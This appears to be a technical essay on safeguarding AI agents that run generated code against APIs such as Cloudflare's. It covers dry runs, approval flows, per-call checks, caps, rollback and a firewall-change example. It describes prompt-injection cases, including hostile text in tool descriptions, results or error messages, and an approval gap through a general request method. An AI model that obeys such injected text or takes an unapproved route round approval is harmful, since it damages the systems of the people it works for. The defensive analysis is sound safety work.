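A label blocks a tool only if the gateway checks it against a policy on who may use which kind of tool. If a file's author leaves the label out, DADL doesn't infer one. MCP's own annotations have a more cautious default. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a tool without annotations is assumed to make destructive changes. A company that uses DADL could get the same protection by refusing every tool without a label.

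The format also relies on the gateway to handle some difficult cases. For example, a library author can combine several tools into a fixed program and label it "read" even though it calls a dangerous tool. To catch this, Dunkel's own software checks each tool call inside the program against that tool's label.

Arguments are harder to control, because they can turn a harmless call into a harmful one. For example, a tool that changes the address in a firewall rule may also be able to switch the rule off, and both changes are labeled "write". To allow one and forbid the other, a policy has to check the arguments as well as the label.

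### Before the program runs

#### Checks on the code

Static analysis means examining a program's text without running it. Dunkel's software uses it to find the API tools that a program calls, and his sandbox forbids functions that turn text into new code. Such checks are good at finding a forbidden function or a deletion that the program calls by name. Like a human reviewer, they can't determine a value that depends on an API response. A strict checker could reject every program that uses such values to choose which methods to call, but some of those programs would be harmless.

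Type checking compares a program with the stubs. It can catch a misspelled field or a missing identifier before the first call, so these errors don't stop the program halfway. But it can't catch a cache time of 5 seconds where the user wanted 5 minutes, because both are numbers.

It also depends on complete types. Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* explains that its software uses the type `unknown` when it can't convert a schema. The reference also describes one way to connect tools in which the software doesn't check inputs against their schemas.

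#### A dry run

In a dry run, the host carries out the program's read requests but only records its write requests. This produces a list of intended changes, with the old and new value of each setting. A person can check the list without knowing JavaScript, and can see how many items the program will change and which ones. This is often unclear from the code alone.

After approval, the host should apply the listed changes rather than run the program again, because the data might have changed in the meantime and the program could produce different changes. The host should also compare each current value with the old value on the list, and stop if a colleague has edited the setting since the list was made.

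Some programs don't suit a dry run because a later step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, a program that creates a list of blocked addresses and attaches it to 50 sites needs the list's identifier, which doesn't exist until the API creates the list. Reviewers can also overlook one odd change among 49 identical ones, so the software should group identical changes and show the exceptions separately. No published study appears to measure how many of an agent's mistakes people catch when they review proposed changes this way.

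Cloudflare's experimental runtime requests approval for one call at a time. However, a developer could give the program a single method that accepts a list of changes, and require approval for that method. The prompt would then contain all 50 changes. Cloudflare stores up to a million characters of arguments, which leaves plenty of room for the list.

#### Where the approval request comes from

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, updated in July 2026, compares three ways to ask a person:

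| Method | Who adds the pause | What the person sees | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | The MCP server's developer | A form or web page requested by the server | Usually minutes |
| Workflow approval | The developer of the agent's application | Whatever the application shows | Months or longer |
| Code mode approval | The agent's developer | The method and arguments of one call | Until an expiry time, 24 hours by default |

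Elicitation, a feature of MCP, lets a server pause during a tool call to ask the user for input. Anthropic recommends it for confirming destructive actions, among other uses. It suits code mode servers well because the individual requests inside a program are visible to the server but not to the client. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* tells developers to enforce permissions and any required approval in the host's request function, before a change takes effect.

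The workflow method can hold a task for much longer. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours. It can also require several people to approve a sensitive operation.

How an approval request reaches the user also matters. OpusDNS's *Approvals and confirmations* describes how a domain registrar's server holds back certain changes until the user approves them. If the client supports elicitation in the July 2026 version of MCP, it shows its own prompt naming the operation. Otherwise the agent passes on the details and asks for approval. The user then depends on the agent to describe the change correctly, and a model misled by hostile text may not.

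A gap in the approval rules can make any of these safeguards useless. Cloudflare's *Use an OpenAPI service with Code Mode* describes a connector that turns each API operation into a separate method, so a developer can require approval only for deletions. But according to the Cloudflare reference, every such connector also has a general request method. Unless the developer restricts that method too, a program could use it to make the same deletion without approval.

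### While the program runs

Cloudflare states the principle for this stage in one line: "Code execution does not replace authorization." The host, outside the sandbox, should check every API call before adding the credential. For the firewall task, the check could be as short as this:

```
function check(call, task) {
  if (call.access === "read") return;
  if (call.tool !== "update_rule") throw new Error("Not allowed");
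  if (!task.sites.includes(call.site)) throw new Error("Wrong site");
  if (++task.changes > 50) throw new Error("Too many changes");
}
```

The program can't avoid this check, however it builds its requests, because every request has to pass through the host. Dunkel's gateway also checks every call, and it records both refused and successful calls. He points out that the gateway checks each call separately, so hostile text can still lead the model to combine permitted calls in a harmful sequence.

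The last line of the check is a cap, which limits the damage even from mistakes nobody foresaw. A cap of 20 deletions would have stopped the clean-up task behind Cloudflare's February outage within its first minute. The cap has to apply to the whole task, because an agent that hit a per-program limit could write another program and continue.

Choosing the cap can be difficult. The firewall task should make exactly 50 changes, but nobody knows in advance how many old DNS records a clean-up should delete. A dry run can supply the number.

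The host can also stop a run at the first unexpected result. After each change, it reads the setting back and compares it with the intended value. Software does this more reliably than a model, which recognised only 58.8% of plausible but wrong values in Kraishan's tests. The check catches cases where the API ignored or altered the change, but not a mistake in the intended value. Stopping partway can also leave some sites changed and others unchanged.

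### After the run

#### Logs

To repair a mistake, a company needs to know which calls the program made. Cloudflare's runtime marks each call as "executing" before sending it and as "applied" after recording the result. If the host crashes between those two steps, the log shows which change may or may not have happened, so a person can check it before anyone runs the program again.

By default, the runtime keeps records of only the last 50 finished runs. An agent that runs 50 programs a day would lose each record after about a day, long before the payroll page failed in the earlier DNS example. Developers can raise the limit or copy the log elsewhere.

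#### Rollback

To roll back changes, Cloudflare's runtime goes through the completed calls in reverse order and runs an undo function for each method that has one. Developers have to write these functions, which receive the original call's arguments and result. If a call changes a rule and the API returns only the new value, the developer must also save the old value so the undo function can restore it.

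Calls without an undo function stay in effect, and the runtime continues past any undo that fails. It marks the run as "rolled back" if it reversed at least one call. A person who reads only that status could believe all 50 sites are back to normal when 49 aren't.

Rollback works best for simple additions. In a Cloudflare tutorial, an agent adds documents to a knowledge base, and the user can roll back a mistaken save. A change to a firewall rule is harder to undo safely, because a colleague may have edited the rule since, and rollback could erase that edit.

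Versioned settings are more dependable than undo functions because the company saves a full copy of the configuration before each change. It can then restore the exact earlier text of a rule even if nobody wrote code to undo the change. Neither method can reverse what happened in the meantime, such as an intruder logging in while a rule was off.

#### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the agent changes one site, tests it, and continues only if the test passes. This limits a mistake to the first site even if every earlier check missed it, as long as the test covers the affected behaviour and the fault appears quickly. A short test wouldn't have revealed the missing payroll page.

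### A layered defence against hostile text

Felendler and colleagues built a defence for code mode and tested it on their own four attacks. A second language model reads the file names and tool descriptions before the agent writes its program. If it finds text that looks like an instruction, the system stops and alerts the user. Software then checks the program for dangerous code, and the program runs in a container with time and resource limits. Finally, a model compares the result with the user's request and blocks results or errors that contain instructions.

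The paper matches each kind of attack to a defence:

| Attack | Defence assigned to it |
|---|---|
| An instruction in a file that the agent reads while looking for tools | The model that checks names and descriptions |
| A tool description that causes endless retries | The model that checks names and descriptions |
| A result with another person's passkey | Static checks on the program |
| An error message that asks for a new administrator account | The model that checks results and errors |

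The full defence blocked all four attacks in every trial, but Felendler and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who know about it and adapt. Such an attacker could reword an instruction as troubleshooting advice, which worked well against coding agents in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

The paper also gives no separate results for each layer, so the passkey attack is hard to explain. It assigns this attack to the static checks but also says that the generated code appears correct on inspection. The model that checks results may have detected the wrong person's records, but the paper doesn't say so.

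It also does not report false alarms, and there could be many, because legitimate hints in tool descriptions also look like instructions. If the second model blocks these hints, the agent loses information it needs. Blocking an error message also hides from the agent why its program failed.

The container adds little protection against these attacks. Felendler and colleagues stress that several succeeded without leaving the sandbox, because the program was allowed to make the harmful calls. The final check runs after the program has finished, so it can keep hostile text away from the agent but can't undo calls already made.

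### Changing a firewall rule on 50 sites

A company manages 60 websites. On each one, a firewall rule blocks everyone outside the office from the page where staff edit the site. The office is getting a new internet address, so the company asks its agent to update the rule on 50 sites. The other ten belong to a partner and must stay as they are.

The model finds the right rules but reverses the condition. The new rule blocks visitors at the new address, when it should block everyone else. This locks staff out of the page and opens it to all other visitors. The API accepts the rule because it is valid.

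| Safeguard | What it would stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for firewall rules on the 50 sites | Changes to DNS or the partner's sites | The reversed condition |
| Endpoint list without deletion | Deleting the rules | Switching rules off with the update tool |
| Type check | A misspelled field or missing identifier | The reversed condition |
| Approval of the list from a dry run | The reversed condition, if the reviewer notices it | A wrong office address supplied by the user |
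| Check on each call | Changes to other sites, or more than 50 changes | A wrong value in a permitted change |
| Staged rollout with a test | The reversed condition, after one site | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
| Log and saved settings | Nothing, but they speed up the repair | Anything that happened before the repair |

Most of the automatic checks miss the main mistake because they limit which settings the agent may change but don't check whether the new value makes sense. Catching that mistake requires a reviewer who understands the rule, or a test of the website itself.

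The test needs to confirm that someone outside the office can't open the page and that someone at the new address can. Testing only from outside would catch the reversed condition but miss a wrong office address, which would block both outsiders and staff.

Different safeguards would apply to hostile text. Suppose the description of one rule contains a false instruction to switch off all rules for maintenance, and the model obeys. The credential and the update tool both permit this. The dry run would show 50 rules changing from "on" to "off", which a reviewer would very likely notice. If the company skipped the review, the check on each call would also need to refuse any call that switches a rule off.

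### What the safeguards cost

#### Approvals and delay

If an agent proposes 50 changes and each needs its own approval, a person has to answer 50 prompts. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes. Reading all the changes in one list, at five seconds per line, takes about four minutes and lets the reviewer compare them. Fifty nearly identical prompts also encourage people to click "approve" without reading.

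Separate approvals also create more work for Cloudflare's runtime, because it restarts the program after each one. With 50 approvals, the program would run 51 times. The program must also make its calls one at a time, since parallel calls might arrive in a different order after a restart and end the run with an error. Code mode then loses the speed it gains from parallel calls.

A staged rollout mainly slows the job down. If the agent changes one site, waits ten minutes, changes five more and waits again before changing the remaining 44, the job takes at least 20 minutes instead of perhaps a few seconds. Cloudflare's sandbox stops a program after 60 seconds by default, so the developer has to split the job into several programs or use a workflow that can wait. For an urgent firewall change during an attack, 20 minutes may be too long.

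#### Keeping labels and lists up to date

Someone has to label every operation. At one minute each, labeling the 2,594 tools in the full version of Cloudflare's API would take about 43 hours, not counting the time to check the labels. Dunkel's public library has only 195 tools for Cloudflare. A company that uses the library's Cloudflare file gets a list it can review, but loses most of the breadth that makes code mode attractive. At the library's median of 13 lines per tool, a file for all 2,594 tools would have nearly 34,000 lines.

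Language models reduce the writing involved. Dunkel reports that a model can draft a file from an API's documentation, that the work takes between 5 and 60 minutes, and that he made most of the library this way. The drafts still need review, because a model that misunderstands an endpoint may well give it the wrong label.

Files also go out of date when the provider changes its API. DADL records when somebody last reviewed each file, which makes old files easy to find but doesn't update them. Dunkel admits that the format is no better in this respect than a hand-written MCP server.

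#### Tokens

Turning code mode off is the simplest way to restore individual tools, but it brings back about 244,000 tokens of tool definitions, according to Glama's copy of Cloudflare's project description.

A company could restore only the 30 most dangerous operations as named tools, each with its own approval prompt, and keep code mode for reading and ordinary changes. At Cloudflare's average of 451 tokens per full definition, these tools would add about 13,500 tokens. That would cost less than two cents each time the model reads them, at the $1.25 per million tokens used earlier. The host would also have to block the same 30 operations inside execute(), or the model could still call them from a program.
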